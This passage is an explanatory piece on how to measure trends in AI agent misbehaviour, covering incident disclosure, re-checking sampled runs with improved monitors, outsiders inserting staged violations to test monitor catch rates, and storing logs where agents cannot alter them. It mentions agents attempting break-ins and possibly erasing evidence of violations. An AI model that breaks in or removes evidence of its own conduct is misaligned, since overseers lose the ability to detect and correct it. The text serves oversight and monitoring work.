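OpenAI itself says that its published reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs", in a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. To measure a trend, developers would need to publish much more than a list of cases:

- the number and length of agent runs, separated into training, testing, internal work and customers' use
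- which runs had internet access, which had safeguards switched on and how many involved tasks that agents could not complete
- the dates on which each case happened, the developer found it and the public learned of it
- how the developer found each case, and whether it was a break-in, a failed attempt or a near miss

The recording rate also has to stay the same, which is difficult while monitoring software keeps improving. To address this, a developer can store the records of a random sample of runs from each quarter and check them all with the same monitor. When a better monitor is released, the developer can run it on the old samples too. OpenAI has used its latest methods to re-examine millions of past runs, so this is practical for a large company.

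The samples would need to be large. If agents misbehave in one run in 1,000, it would take nearly 50,000 runs from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate had halved. Outsiders should choose the samples, because a developer could otherwise leave out its riskiest tests. These outsiders could also insert staged violations to measure how many the monitor catches. If it catches 60% one year and 90% the next, they can adjust the incident counts for the difference, provided the staged violations resemble real ones.

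Automated monitors will still miss some cases. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud-based generative AI services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Complaints from website owners and security teams provide a partly independent measure of incidents. If monitors find fewer cases while these groups report more, the monitors have probably become worse at finding them.

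Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and make them available to investigators. The logs need to be stored where agents cannot alter them. Otherwise, a fall in recorded violations could mean that agents have become better at removing the evidence.
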